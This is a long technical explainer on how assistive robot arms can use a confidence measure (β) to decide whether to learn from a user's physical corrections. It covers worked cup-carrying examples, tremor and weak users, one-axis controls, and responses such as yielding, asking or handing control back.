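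The simplest way to use the probability is to multiply the ungated update by it:

θ′ = θ − α × P(E = 1 | β) × (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

The robot makes the full update when the probability is 1, raising the height weight from 0.2 to 0.5 as before, and leaves the weight at 0.2 when the probability is 0. The table shows the calculations for the user's sideways push and a second, mostly downward push. The second push is 4.5 times as strong downward, so it lowers the summed height by 13.5 instead of 3. It lowers the middle of the path by 27 cm, so it makes sense only if the arm was carrying the cup well above the tabletop.

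| | Push (8, 2) | Push (2, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest push with the same effect, u* | (0, 2) | (0, 9) |
| Wasted effort | 68 − 4 = 64 | 85 − 81 = 4 |
| β | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| Probability that height explains it (illustrative) | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Height weight after the ungated update | 0.5 | 1.55 |
| Height weight after the scaled update | 0.215 | 1.28 |

The gate removes 95% of the unintended change from the first push and keeps most of the intended change from the second. The cup still passes too close to the user's chest.

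Each time the arm senses a push, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push and calculates the new feature totals.
2. It searches for u*, the smallest push that would have produced those totals.
3. It calculates β from the wasted effort.
4. It reads P(E = 1 | β) from the fitted curves.
5. It updates the weights in proportion to that probability.
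6. It plans a new path with the new weights. On an assistive arm, it must also check this path against the protected constraints before it keeps the weights.

Bobu and colleagues would ideally have run this loop 60 times a second, but planning a path took too long. Their robot therefore ignored further force readings until it finished the update. The person stopped pushing when they felt the arm change course.

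### What the full formula adds

The scaled update above simplifies the 2020 method, which also considers how much the features changed. The full version is

θ′ = θ − α × Γ₁/(Γ₁ + Γ₀) × ΔΦ

with

Γ₁ = P(E = 1 | β) × exp(−θ′ᵀΔΦ)

Γ₀ = P(E = 0 | β) × (ν/π)^(k/2) × exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)

where ΔΦ is short for Φ_corrected − Φ_planned. Γ₁ grows when the push makes the path cheaper under the new weights, as an explained correction should. Γ₀ treats an unexplained correction as random noise around the planned path's totals, and ν sets how small the robot expects that noise to be. If the two kinds of correction were equally likely to produce the observed change, the fraction would reduce to P(E = 1 | β), which gives the simplified update.

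The new weights θ′ appear on both sides of the equation, so the robot has to solve it numerically.

The difficult part is choosing ν. The next table shows the results of the full formula for the push (8, 2), again with a probability of 0.05. Height is in metres for the calculation, the weight and α are rescaled to match, and the answers are converted back to the units used so far.

| ν | Height weight after the push |
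|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.50 |

The robot learns from every correction when ν is either tiny or huge. A tiny ν allows noise of almost any size, so any particular change is improbable as noise. A huge ν allows almost no noise, so any noticeable change is also improbable. In both cases Γ₀ shrinks towards zero, and the robot treats the push as explained by its features.

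Units also matter, because changing them alters the size of Γ₀ but not of Γ₁. With height in decimetres, even the best choice of ν lets the weight rise to 0.48. Designers therefore need to put features on a common scale before they choose ν. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023), for example, restates the method with features that run from 0 to 1.

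One value of ν also suits only a limited range of pushes. If the user pushes in the same direction twice as hard, with (16, 4), the wasted effort rises to 256 and β falls to about 0.004. But with ν = 10 and the same probability of 0.05, the full formula raises the height weight to 0.79, almost as far as the ungated update would, because the change in height is now too large to count as noise.

The simplified update avoids this problem because it cannot move a weight further than the stated fraction of the ungated change. With the harder push, it would raise the height weight to 0.23. It leaves out some evidence that the full formula uses, but an engineer can work out its largest effect in advance. That makes it the better starting point for an assistive arm, unless the designer has tested the full formula on pushes of every strength the arm is likely to receive.

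### One test for each feature

The example so far has only one adjustable feature. When there are several, Bobu and colleagues test them separately rather than together, because people tend to change more than one feature by accident. Each feature gets its own u*, β and pair of fitted curves. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of features, and the robot can run the tests in parallel.

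Suppose the designer adds a feature for distance from the user's body. A single test of both features would compute the smallest push that reproduces the change in height and the change in distance. That push is (8, 2), the same as the user's, so the wasted effort would be zero. β would be as high as the software allows, and the robot would fully update both weights. The accidental dip would again raise the height weight to 0.5.

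Testing each feature separately gives a better answer. For height, the smallest push is (0, 2) and β is 0.016, as before. For distance, the smallest push is (8, 0), the wasted effort is 4 and β is 0.25. If the illustrative probabilities apply to both features, the distance weight moves from 0 to −0.96, four fifths of the way to the ungated value of −1.2, while the height weight moves only to 0.215. The robot learns to keep the cup away from the user's chest and learns almost nothing from the dip.

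Losey and colleagues' one-feature rule also selects distance here, but it updates a feature even when none of the robot's features explains the correction. The confidence test can reject all of the robot's features, or accept two at once if the user clearly meant to change both. The method's open-source code, *beta adaptive pHRI*, includes the ungated update, the one-feature rule and the confidence test as settings in one program, so a team with a JACO arm can compare them directly.

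### A scaled update or a threshold

With the scaled update, the robot never completely refuses a correction. The push (8, 2) still adds 0.015 to the height weight. If the user makes the same push at every drink, 20 pushes will add 0.3 and bring the weight to 0.5, the value a single ungated push would have produced. At three drinks a day, that takes about a week.

The alternative is a threshold, ε. With its existing features, the robot learns nothing from a correction whose β is below ε. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold because the robot must decide whether or not to ask the person to teach it a new feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) keeps the threshold and calculates β for corrections from wasted effort, as in the formula above.

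Both versions base learning on the robot's confidence, β. Bobu (2020), in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, describes the scaled update as learning in proportion to that confidence. She also suggests that a robot could simply dismiss input with a low β if it has a known task and accommodates people's preferences where it can. An arm that serves drinks fits that description well.

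A threshold stops the slow drift but creates an abrupt cutoff. With k = 2, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the robot accepts up to 10 units of wasted effort, which corresponds to a sideways force of about 3.16 newtons. It would learn fully from a push of (3.1, 2) but refuse to learn from one of (3.2, 2). No user could feel that difference, so the arm would seem to learn at random from pushes near the cutoff.

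A designer can combine the two by refusing any correction with β below ε and scaling the update above it. With ε = 0.1, the push (8, 2) would leave the height weight at 0.2, however often the user repeated it, and the push (2, 9) would still raise it to 1.28. The size of the jump in the update at the threshold would then depend on P(E = 1 | β) at that point. If P(E = 1 | β) is 0.3 when β is 0.1, a push just above the threshold causes 30% of the full change instead of all of it.

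The combined rule is safer than scaling alone for lasting changes to an assistive arm, because daily repetition is normal and small errors add up. Scaling alone is probably enough for changes that last only until the current motion ends.

### Calibrating the test

The test has two more settings that a designer could easily get wrong. The first is λ, which sets how much the model assumes people mind effort. Doubling λ halves every β, so the push (2, 9) would drop from 0.25 to 0.125. This doesn't affect a scaled update if the designer fitted the curves with the same λ, because the β values in the labelled data are halved too. Doubling λ after fitting the curves would make every correction look less well explained than it is. A fixed threshold ε doesn't adjust to λ, so a designer who changes λ must also change ε. The same applies to a change in the units of force.

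The second is ν, which matters only in the full formula. Bobu and colleagues recommend using the labelled corrections to choose it. The designer runs the update on each correction and looks for a value of ν with which the weights barely change when E = 0 and change properly when E = 1. They had no way to automate this, and they warn that without such data both λ and ν can strongly affect how well the method works.

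The labelled corrections should come from the people who will use the arm, or from people who push in a similar way. Otherwise the curves could describe how healthy adults waste effort, and the robot could misjudge someone who cannot push straight. A technician could collect the data when installing the arm by asking the user to correct the cup's height several times, and then something for which the robot has no feature. Each feature needs its own examples, so a short list of features keeps this session manageable. The technician might have to spread the session over several days for a user who tires quickly.

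Even a well-calibrated β does not show why the robot's features fail to explain a correction. The robot may lack the relevant feature, it may have learned the feature badly, or the person may have pushed clumsily. Lourenço and colleagues illustrate the second case with a robot that learned to avoid a laptop in one position and then encounters it in another. All three cases produce a low β, and in each the robot should not change its weights until it knows more.

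### Inferring β from whole demonstrations

A person can also teach an arm by guiding it through an entire task while its motors only hold up its own weight. The robot can analyse such a demonstration afterwards, so it has time to estimate θ and β together. It keeps a table of probabilities, b(θ, β), with one entry for every combination of weights and confidence, and updates it after each demonstration x:

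b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × b(θ, β), where P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−βθᵀΦ(x))

There is no effort term, because a person who guides the arm all the way is assumed to care only about the path.

A small example shows how the table works. Suppose the robot considers two preferences, keeping the cup low and keeping it away from a laptop, and three possible paths. Path A costs 0 for someone who wants the cup low and 2 for someone who wants it away from the laptop. Path C is the reverse, and path B costs 1 for both. If all the combinations start out equally likely, one demonstration leads to these probabilities:

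| Demonstrated path | Preference | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low cup | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| A | Away from laptop | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| B | Low cup | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| B | Away from laptop | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Path A is exactly what someone who wants the cup kept low would choose, so the most probable entry combines that preference with the highest β. Path B is a mediocre choice under either preference, so the robot cannot tell the two apart, and low values of β are the most probable for both. A person who chose path B may have cared about something else, such as distance from their body.

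Bobu and colleagues conclude that no preference in the feature space explains a demonstration if the most probable β is below a threshold ε for every set of weights. With ε = 0.5, this rule would flag path B but not path A. The robot can instead skip the threshold and plan the path with the lowest average cost over the whole table. If all the probability is at β = 0, every path is equally likely under every preference, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's beliefs about θ or its plan.

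The robot also has to fix the length of θ. Doubling every weight and halving β gives the same probabilities, so without a fixed length, a high β could mean either strong confidence or small weights. Bobu and colleagues restrict θ to vectors of length 1.

Their version had three features and allowed each weight to be 0, 0.5 or 1 before rescaling, which left 19 distinct combinations. With nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, the table had 171 entries. They couldn't add up the costs of every possible path, so they used a sample of 1,500 varied paths, generated by planning with random weights. They acknowledge that this way of sampling has no theoretical justification, although it worked well in practice.

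They did not use the same method for corrections because of the table's size. Each extra feature roughly triples the number of weight combinations, even on this coarse grid, whereas the separate tests for corrections add only one calculation per feature.

Demonstrations can also reveal features that the robot has but has not learned to weight. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, compare several demonstrations and look for features that vary widely between them. A feature that people care about and control well should stay nearly constant, so wide variation suggests that the demonstrations did not teach the robot what to do about it. A low β, by contrast, points to something that the robot's features may not measure at all. An arm set up from demonstrations could use the variation test before it enters service and the confidence test on every correction after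 that.

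## How well the test works, and for whom it fails

The evidence that β separates explained from unexplained corrections comes mainly from two experiments, each with 12 people and a JACO arm. Bobu and colleagues published both in 2018, and their 2020 paper reports them again with the same statistics, so the two papers count as one body of evidence.

### What the experiments found

In the study of single pushes, β was significantly higher for explained corrections (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). It stayed close to zero for unexplained corrections. It varied widely for explained ones because some people pushed more accurately than others.

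The averages differ significantly, but the robot may still be unable to classify a single push reliably. The standard conversion from F to an effect size, 9.91/(9.91 + 521), gives about 0.02, so whether a push was explained accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β. This may understate how well a threshold would work, since β has no upper limit and a few nearly perfect pushes can dominate the variation. Bobu and colleagues did not report how often the robot would have misjudged a push.

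In the user study, the arm learned while people corrected it. Twelve people aged 18 to 30 each tried the ungated update and the full confidence-based update, without knowing how either worked. The arm carried a cup too high above the table or held it at the wrong angle. In two of the four tasks, the robot lacked the feature the person needed to correct.

Bobu and colleagues measured regret, the gap in feature totals between the path the arm took and the desired path. They also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, which is large if they swing back and forth.

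| Measure | Unexplained corrections | Explained corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the confidence test (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Distance the weights travelled | Shorter with the confidence test (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the confidence test (F(1,7) = 9.15, p = 0.0046). For example, they felt less need to undo their own corrections. Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task (p = 0.348) and understood what they wanted (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly. That is plausible because the test can stop the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not supply the missing feature.

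The survey's reported p of 0.0046 doesn't match its other statistics. An F of 9.15 with 1 and 7 degrees of freedom gives a p of about 0.02. The difference is significant at either value, but the evidence is weaker if the degrees of freedom are right.

### What these samples and tasks cannot show

The results for explained corrections do not prove that the test is harmless when the robot has the right feature. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance how much extra regret is acceptable and then rule out anything larger. With 12 participants, a modest increase in regret could easily go unnoticed.

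The participants came from a university campus, 10 of the 12 had technical backgrounds, and neither paper mentions anyone with a motor impairment. Nanavati and colleagues report that nearly half of user studies of physically assistive robots include nobody with the disabilities the robot is meant to help with.

The tasks were also easier to interpret than those in daily life. Participants first saw the faulty path and then the path they should teach, so they always knew what to correct. The objects stayed in the same places, and each person completed only two recorded rounds per task with each method. We therefore can't tell from the study what happens when someone has only a vague preference, changes their mind, or corrects the same arm for months. The study also compared the confidence test only with the ungated update, so whether the test does better than Losey and colleagues' simpler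 one-feature rule remains unknown.

No other group appears to have published a replication. Researchers have mostly reused the formula in other work. Lourenço and colleagues, for example, applied it to a simulated JACO that people corrected with a cursor, and ran no user study. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (November 2026) still cites both original papers. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022), Bobu and Peng acknowledge that reliable detection remains difficult in many real situations.

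### When a known feature resembles the missing one

A correction can mislead the robot if a missing feature changes along with one the robot has. Bobu and colleagues found this in a separate study of demonstrations, in which 12 people guided a JACO arm carrying a cup from a shelf to the table, past a laptop. The robot had a feature for closeness to the laptop but none for distance from the person's body.

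In one set-up, participants kept the cup away from their bodies, and the robot correctly had low confidence in every preference. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the body also stayed well clear of the laptop. After one of these demonstrations, the robot was highly confident that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Its confidence was low when other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path around their bodies. Combining all 12 demonstrations kept confidence low, although avoiding the laptop still scored somewhat better than the other preferences.

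The formula for β has the same weakness when the input is a push. Suppose the user pushes the cup straight away from their chest, with no dip, and the robot's only feature is distance from a laptop. If the direction away from the laptop differs from the direction of the push by an angle φ, the wasted effort is

W = ‖u‖² sin²φ

The table shows the resulting β for two strengths of push, with two directions of pushing and λ = 1 as before.

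| Angle between the two directions | β for a push of 8 newtons | β for a push of 4 newtons |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.52 | 2.07 |
| 20° | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 30° | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0.016 | 0.06 |

When the two directions differ by 10°, a push of 8 newtons gets a higher β than the mostly downward push (2, 9), which had a β of 0.25, so the robot would learn to avoid the laptop. The user would get what they wanted until someone moved the laptop, and then the cup could pass close to the user's chest again. A weaker push makes this confusion more likely. At 4 newtons, β still reaches 0.25 when the directions differ by 30°.

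### Features that are hard to show, and feature spaces that fit everything

The robot can also have low confidence even when it has the right feature. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, and the feature measured this by summing the cup's distances from the table along the path. The best path by that measure drops to the table at once and then runs just above it. Most participants lowered the cup gradually, which looks more natural but scores worse. One such demonstration left the robot unsure which of several preferences the person had, but all 12 demonstrations together clearly indicated the right one.

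Merker and colleagues model this problem by giving each feature its own β. If the β for height is close to zero, any weight on height explains the demonstrations equally well, so the robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about height or cares but found it hard to demonstrate. Their solution is to ask the person about that feature.

Adding features can cause the opposite error. If the robot tests them together, it can miss the wasted effort, as it did with height and distance for the push (8, 2).

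Testing features one at a time avoids this, but each feature adds another chance of an accidental match. Suppose each of a robot's features responds to pushes along a random direction in a plane. A push of 8 newtons gets a β of at least 0.25 for any feature whose direction is within about 14.5° of the push. The chance that at least one feature matches by accident is 16% with one feature, 50% with four and 83% with ten. In three dimensions, the chance with ten features falls to about 39%, which is still a high rate of wrong acceptance.

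Bobu and Peng call this problem feature confusion and expect it especially in highly expressive representations, such as those a neural network learns. Each correction may fit some preference, so the robot detects a problem only when no single preference fits all the corrections.

A richer model can still learn better when the designer has left out a relevant feature. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compares a learner that assumes no fixed structure with methods that rely on features. When the robot knew every relevant feature, the unstructured learner did worse at first. When one feature was missing, it matched or beat the others, including one that used its first four interactions to try to learn that feature. But a learner that can fit almost any correction can also fit an accidental dip, so an assistive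 arm that uses one needs another way to decide which corrections to trust.

### Tremor, spasm and weakness

A low β can also mean that the robot has the right features but the wrong model of the person. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell these cases apart, and Lourenço and colleagues leave the problem to future work. The problem matters most for the people assistive arms are meant to help, because the Boltzmann model treats pushes close to the one that takes the least effort as most likely, and a person with tremor or spasms may be unable to make them.

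The calculations below derive the size of the problem from the formula for β. No published experiment appears to have tested them.

For small pushes, each feature changes roughly in proportion to the force, so engineers can treat the relationship as linear. The smallest push with the same effect is then the part of the actual push that changes the tested features. The wasted effort is the squared size of the rest, which changes none of them.

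Suppose tremor adds a random force with standard deviation σ in each of k directions, and the robot tests d features that respond independently to the push. A perfectly aimed push wastes no effort by itself, so all its wasted effort comes from the tremor in the remaining k − d directions:

average W = (k − d)σ²

At that average, the confidence is

β = k / (2λ(k − d)σ²)

In the cup example, the user can push in two directions and the robot tests only height. With a tremor of σ = 3 newtons, the average wasted effort is 9 and β is 0.11. A person who aims perfectly but has this tremor therefore scores lower than someone with steady hands who makes the careless push (2, 9). The next table shows how often a robot with a threshold of ε = 0.1 would refuse perfectly aimed downward pushes, assuming the tremor follows a normal distribution.

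| Tremor σ, in newtons | Average W | β at that average | Well-aimed pushes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 11% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.11 | 29% |
| 5 | 25 | 0.04 | 53% |

The test also misses some tremor. In this example, it counts only sideways tremor as wasted effort. Vertical tremor changes the cup's height, so the robot treats it as part of the correction. If a trembling hand with σ = 3 rests on the arm, its sideways force is below 2 newtons about half the time. In those cases β exceeds 0.25, and the robot learns from a touch that wasn't meant as a correction.

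A spasm can likewise produce either error. If it throws the arm sideways during a deliberate downward push, the robot refuses the correction. If it drives the arm straight down with 6 newtons of force, the push wastes no effort, so the robot has full confidence in it and raises the height weight from 0.2 to 1.1.

The robot can wrongly accept corrections from users who are too weak to push hard. Wasted effort can never exceed the squared force of the whole push, so with k = 2, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the robot cannot refuse any push weaker than about 3.16 newtons. If a user's strongest push is 3 newtons, the robot never refuses their corrections, even when they push straight sideways with only a slight dip.

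### Controls with one or two axes

Many users do not push the arm at all. *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (2020) describes the common commercial form of sip-and-puff control for a robot arm. Modes scroll past on a screen, and the user breathes out to choose one, then breathes in or out to move the arm back and forth in that mode. A person with a one-dimensional interface must switch between six modes to fully control the gripper's position and orientation (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020, *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*).

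With a one-axis control (k = 1), any command that changes the tested feature is itself the smallest command with that effect. The wasted effort is then zero, so the robot always has full confidence in the command and the gate never refuses it. If the command doesn't change the feature, there is nothing to learn from it.

Suppose the user wants the cup farther from their chest but has selected the vertical mode by mistake. When they breathe out, the cup goes down. This looks like an efficient correction to height, so the robot increases the weight on height, just as the ungated update would.

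The search for the smallest push should include only commands the user could have given, even though this means the test cannot protect a one-axis user. Searching every direction in space would lead the robot to refuse corrections wrongly. Suppose a feature responds to movement along a diagonal, 45° from vertical, and the user can only move the cup vertically. A vertical command equivalent to 8 newtons would appear to waste 32 units of effort, which gives a β of 0.03, although the user chose the best command available.

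A second axis helps only if it lets the user make the movement they want. Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues (*In Time and Space*, 2023) note that most standard input devices have two axes. In the conventional control scheme they used for comparison, one mode combines vertical movement with rolling the gripper. A user in this mode can waste effort by rolling the cup, so β is no longer always at its maximum. But they still can't move the cup away from their chest, so their commands can't show that they want to.

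The robot could instead treat a series of commands as one correction, from the first movement until the user stops. Moving the cup 24 cm away from the chest in one mode and 6 cm down in another would then count as a single, mostly sideways correction. The robot can calculate wasted effort from the combined displacement, with λ and ε adjusted to the new units. This helps only when the user makes both movements, because a single command in the wrong mode would still look fully explained.

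### Calibrating the test for one user

The simplest way to account for a user's weakness is to measure force relative to what that person can manage. A user with a quarter of the strength assumed in the cup example might push with (2, 0.5) instead of (8, 2). The wasted effort then falls from 64 to 4, and β rises from 0.016 to 0.25. Multiplying λ by 16 for this user brings β back to 0.016. The robot would need separate settings for a caregiver and a way to tell who is pushing.

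For tremor, the height corrections from the technician's calibration session can also be used to estimate σ from the sideways force in each push. The typical error is about 24% with ten pushes and about 10% with 50. The user may not need to make 50 pushes, because the robot can take many force readings during each one.

Calibration works better when the tremor is small compared with the user's deliberate force. Suppose a user has σ = 3 and their unexplained corrections have an intended sideways force of 8 newtons. If the robot refuses pushes with more than 4 newtons of sideways force, it wrongly refuses 18% of well-aimed downward pushes and wrongly accepts 9% of the sideways ones. If the intended sideways force is only 3 newtons, the two kinds of push overlap so much that no calibration can fully separate them, and a cutoff of 3 newtons leads to 32% wrong refusals and 48% wrong acceptances.

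Nejati Javaremi and Argall's study is some guide to whose data to use. Eight people with spinal cord injury and 12 without operated a Kinova MICO arm with a joystick, a sip-and-puff switch and a head array, which the user operates by moving their head. The frequency and smoothness of commands and the number of mode switches depended strongly on the interface. Injury made little difference to these measures, except the frequency of joystick commands. But the smoothness of the arm's motion did depend on injury, and varied greatly between individuals.

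A manufacturer could therefore start with curves for each interface and let a technician adjust them for the user. The injured participants averaged 45 years old and the uninjured ones 27, so age may explain some of the difference between the groups. The study supports personal calibration only indirectly, because participants steered the arm through whole tasks rather than correcting its preferences.

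Clinicians may not need to design the measurements from scratch. *The Interface Usage Skills Test* (2022) describes an open-source tool for measuring how a person operates a control interface. Its developers created it because they knew of no standard assessment. The tool does not measure β, but a similar session could supply the commands needed to fit the curves.

A calibration can also go out of date within a day. Nejati Javaremi and Argall note that pain and fatigue change how much help a person needs. In their injured group, people who found a task harder also tended to give less smooth commands (r = −0.37). The robot could monitor smoothness and stop making lasting changes when the user's commands become much less smooth than normal for that user.

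### Pooling repeated corrections

If the user makes the same correction several times, the robot can average the pushes before it calculates β. Averaging n pushes divides the variance of the tremor by n, if the tremor is independent from push to push. With σ = 3, averaging four pushes cuts the average wasted effort from 9 to 2.25 and raises β from 0.11 to 0.44. With ε = 0.1, the share of perfectly aimed downward corrections that the robot refuses falls from 29% to about 3.5%. Averaging doesn't help when the user repeats the push (8, 2), because four repetitions still average about (8, 2), so β remains low and the robot refuses them.

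Averaging over the length of one push can help in a similar way, because tremor moves the hand back and forth. But averaging adds a delay and does little about a spasm that pushes in one direction throughout.

The demonstration study supports pooling, because all 12 demonstrations together revealed a preference for staying near the table that a single demonstration could not. In another set-up, the robot had a laptop feature and people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence, but two came too close to the laptop. Combining all 12 lowered the most probable β from 100, its value after the best demonstration, to about 1, and put more of the probability on the correct preference. However, these demonstrations came from 12 different people, while an assistive arm would pool corrections from one person, whose mistakes may be much more alike.

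Pooling cannot remove a mistake that the person makes every time. If the user's arm sinks under its own weight, every sideways push will include the same downward force of 2 newtons, and so will the average. A technician could measure this force by asking the user for purely sideways pushes, and the robot could subtract it before learning. The push (8, 2) would become (8, 0), and the robot would not change the weight it gives to height.

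When features are correlated, the robot needs varied corrections to tell them apart. If the laptop always sits in the same place, twenty pushes away from the chest will all look like pushes away from the laptop. Corrections made after someone moves the laptop are more informative.

The robot also has to wait for enough corrections. If the user has three drinks a day and corrects the robot once per drink, it won't have four pushes until the second day, and the user has to put up with the fault until then. Bobu and Peng likewise consider collecting extra data burdensome and poorly suited to a robot that must decide from a few observations.

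### Detecting slips at the interface

For someone with a one-axis control, the robot needs evidence other than wasted effort. Gopinath and colleagues estimate how likely a person is to have meant the command that the device measured. They build a model of each user in two short sessions. In one, the user sees an action, such as switching mode, and chooses the breath that produces it. In the other, the user sees a prompt for a particular breath, such as a soft puff, and the software records the breath the device detects. The user has five seconds to respond to each prompt.

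If a is the action the person wants, i the breath they intend and m the breath the device measures, the probability of each action is

P(a | m) ∝ P(a) × Σ P(m | i) P(i | a)

where the sum runs over every breath the person might have intended.

Suppose a soft puff raises the cup and a hard puff changes the mode. In the prompted session, one user produces a soft puff 90% of the time when asked for one, and 30% of the time when asked for a hard one. If the user knows the commands well and is equally likely to want either action, the probability that a measured soft puff was meant to raise the cup is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. For a user who makes that slip only 5% of the time, the probability is about 0.95.

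The robot could multiply its update by this probability, as it does with P(E = 1 | β), or refuse to learn when the probability is too low. With a one-axis control, β is always at its maximum, so this probability may be the only factor that reduces the update.

Gopinath and colleagues tested their model with 10 people who used sip-and-puff to steer a simulated point robot. When the software calculated with high confidence that a command was a mistake, it either blocked the command or replaced it with the one it inferred the person had intended. Replacing commands gave the shortest completion times and significantly improved the success rate. Blocking them made people slower than they were with no assistance, partly because they had to stop and work out which command the system would accept. Both kinds of assistance kept successful trials to the minimum of five mode switches, while unassisted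 users needed up to three times as many.

Participants in that study followed set paths, so the best next action was known and the software could use it to choose P(a). When a robot arm is learning a user's preferences from corrections, the best action isn't known in advance. The software can still use the record of how often this person's breaths go wrong, but its conclusions will be less certain.

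The slow times with blocking are less of a concern for a gate on learning, because the robot can still carry out a doubtful command without learning from it.

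## Responding to a correction the robot cannot explain

In the cup example, the gate blocks learning from the push (8, 2), so the weight on height stays at 0.2. The cup still passes too close to the user's chest, so the robot needs a response for the rest of this drink and for every later one.

### Five possible responses

| Response | What the arm does | Main advantage | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
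| Discard and carry on | Gives way to the hand, then returns to its planned path | An accidental push has no further effect | At least one push at every drink |
| Yield without learning | Follows the bent path until the cup arrives, then forgets it | The user gets more room this time | One push at every drink |
| Stop and ask | Pauses and asks what the user wanted | The user knows the answer | A reply by voice, straw or joystick |
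| Hand control back | Stops steering and lets the user drive | It works even if the robot has misunderstood the whole task | Steering the rest of the way |
| Learn the missing feature | Asks for examples of what it lacks | The user can stop repeating the correction | A teaching session |

The robot doesn't need the right feature to yield for the rest of the motion, because it can follow the bent path without knowing why the user pushed. If the user pushes at the middle waypoint, the four remaining waypoints lie 19.2, 14.4, 9.6 and 4.8 cm farther to the side than planned. The bend also includes the accidental dip, so the robot has to check the new path against the protected constraints before following it.

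### When discarding is the wrong advice

In their 2020 paper on situational confidence, Bobu and colleagues recommend different responses for different settings. If a person and a robot are handling an object together, the robot may need to stop and ask for clarification. If the robot is assisting someone at close quarters and receives only occasional corrections, they suggest it may be appropriate for the robot to discard any it cannot explain and continue.

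This is good advice for a push that happens once, such as a caregiver's elbow knocking the arm. It works badly for a user who wants more room at every drink, because repeating the push does not raise its β. At three drinks a day, that person has to push the arm nearly 1,100 times a year, with 8 newtons of force each time.

Repetition suggests that a push is deliberate, since accidents rarely recur in the same place and direction. A designer could have the arm yield to unexplained pushes and offer to learn the missing feature after the third similar one. The arm should deliver the cup before making the offer, because stopping in mid-air to ask would keep a full cup close to the user's chest, which is what they objected to.

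The robot should keep each correction it cannot explain, along with the path it was following at the time, because it needs both to recognise a repeated push.

### Telling the user that nothing was learned

If the arm yields silently, the user may assume it has learned the correction and find out at the next drink that it hasn't. A short message can prevent this: "I moved the cup over this time, but I don't know why you pushed it. Next time I'll take the old path."

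*Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on such messages, from two studies of robots that display their guesses about a user's goal. In an online study, 25 people watched the start of a simulated arm's motion and chose whether to guide it or let it continue. Another 10 people steered a real arm towards a green cube with a gamepad. In half the trials, a display showed the probability the robot assigned to each possible goal. People gave significantly less input with the display in both studies, and the in-person group preferred having it.

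Hoegerman and colleagues concluded that people who can see the robot's guess are more likely to step in when it is wrong and let go when it is right. So they changed the robot's learning rule to count letting go as evidence for the displayed guess. In a further study, 12 people completed three kitchen tasks with significantly fewer inputs when the robot used both the display and the new rule.

These results support showing users what the robot believes, but the researchers did not test a message saying that the robot had learned nothing. Their learning rule also needs care on an assistive arm, where a user may let go because they are tired. The robot should not treat the lack of another push as agreement with the old path.

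The message could become irritating if the robot repeated it at every drink, so the robot could give it in full the first time and then use a short tone or a symbol on the screen.

### Handing control back

Handing control back is most useful when the user is steering the arm and the robot has misjudged where they want to go. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, developed a method for this called CASA. The robot has a list of known goals, each with its own cost function, and calculates a separate β for each one:

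β = tk / (2(S + c))

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of directions the user controls, and c comes from a prior on β, as it did for a single push. S is the extra cost of the user's route. To find it, the robot adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the best way to finish, then subtracts the cost of the best complete path. The formula includes t because people have more chances to make small errors as time passes.

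The robot then blends its own commands with the user's, using the β of the most likely goal:

user's share of control = min(1, 1/β)

Suppose the arm knows two destinations, the user's mouth and the table. After 10 time steps in three directions, tk is 30, and c is 1. If the user's route has an extra cost of 2 for the mouth, β is 5 and the user has 20% of the control. If the user is heading for a shelf the arm doesn't know about, the extra cost might be 29 for the mouth and higher for the table. The highest β is then 0.5, and the user has full control.

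A robot that only compares its known goals can miss that none of them explains the correction well. If the route to the shelf is 1,000 times as likely for someone heading to the mouth as for someone heading to the table, the comparison gives the mouth a probability of 99.9%, even though the mouth explains the route poorly. In one of Zurek and colleagues' tests with an unknown goal, a robot using this comparison would quickly have taken all control from the user, while the confidence estimate β stayed low enough for the user to keep control.

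When β is below a threshold for every known goal, the robot asks for demonstrations. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to work out a cost function for the new goal from those demonstrations, then adds the goal to its list.

Zurek and colleagues tested CASA with 11 people aged 20 to 30, most with technical backgrounds, who steered a simulated JACO arm from a keyboard. The tasks were reaching a known goal, reaching an unknown goal, and pouring from a cup. Pouring was also new to the robot. The researchers compared CASA with no assistance and with a standard method that always helps towards the most likely known goal.

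| Situation | Result with CASA |
|---|---|
| Known goal | Fewer key presses (p < 0.0001) and less error (p = 0.0013) than with no assistance, and about as good as the standard method |
| New tasks, before learning | Fewer key presses (p = 0.0005) and less error (p = 0.005) than with the standard method, and almost the same as no assistance |
| Unknown goal, after five demonstrations | Fewer key presses than with no assistance, but no improvement in error |
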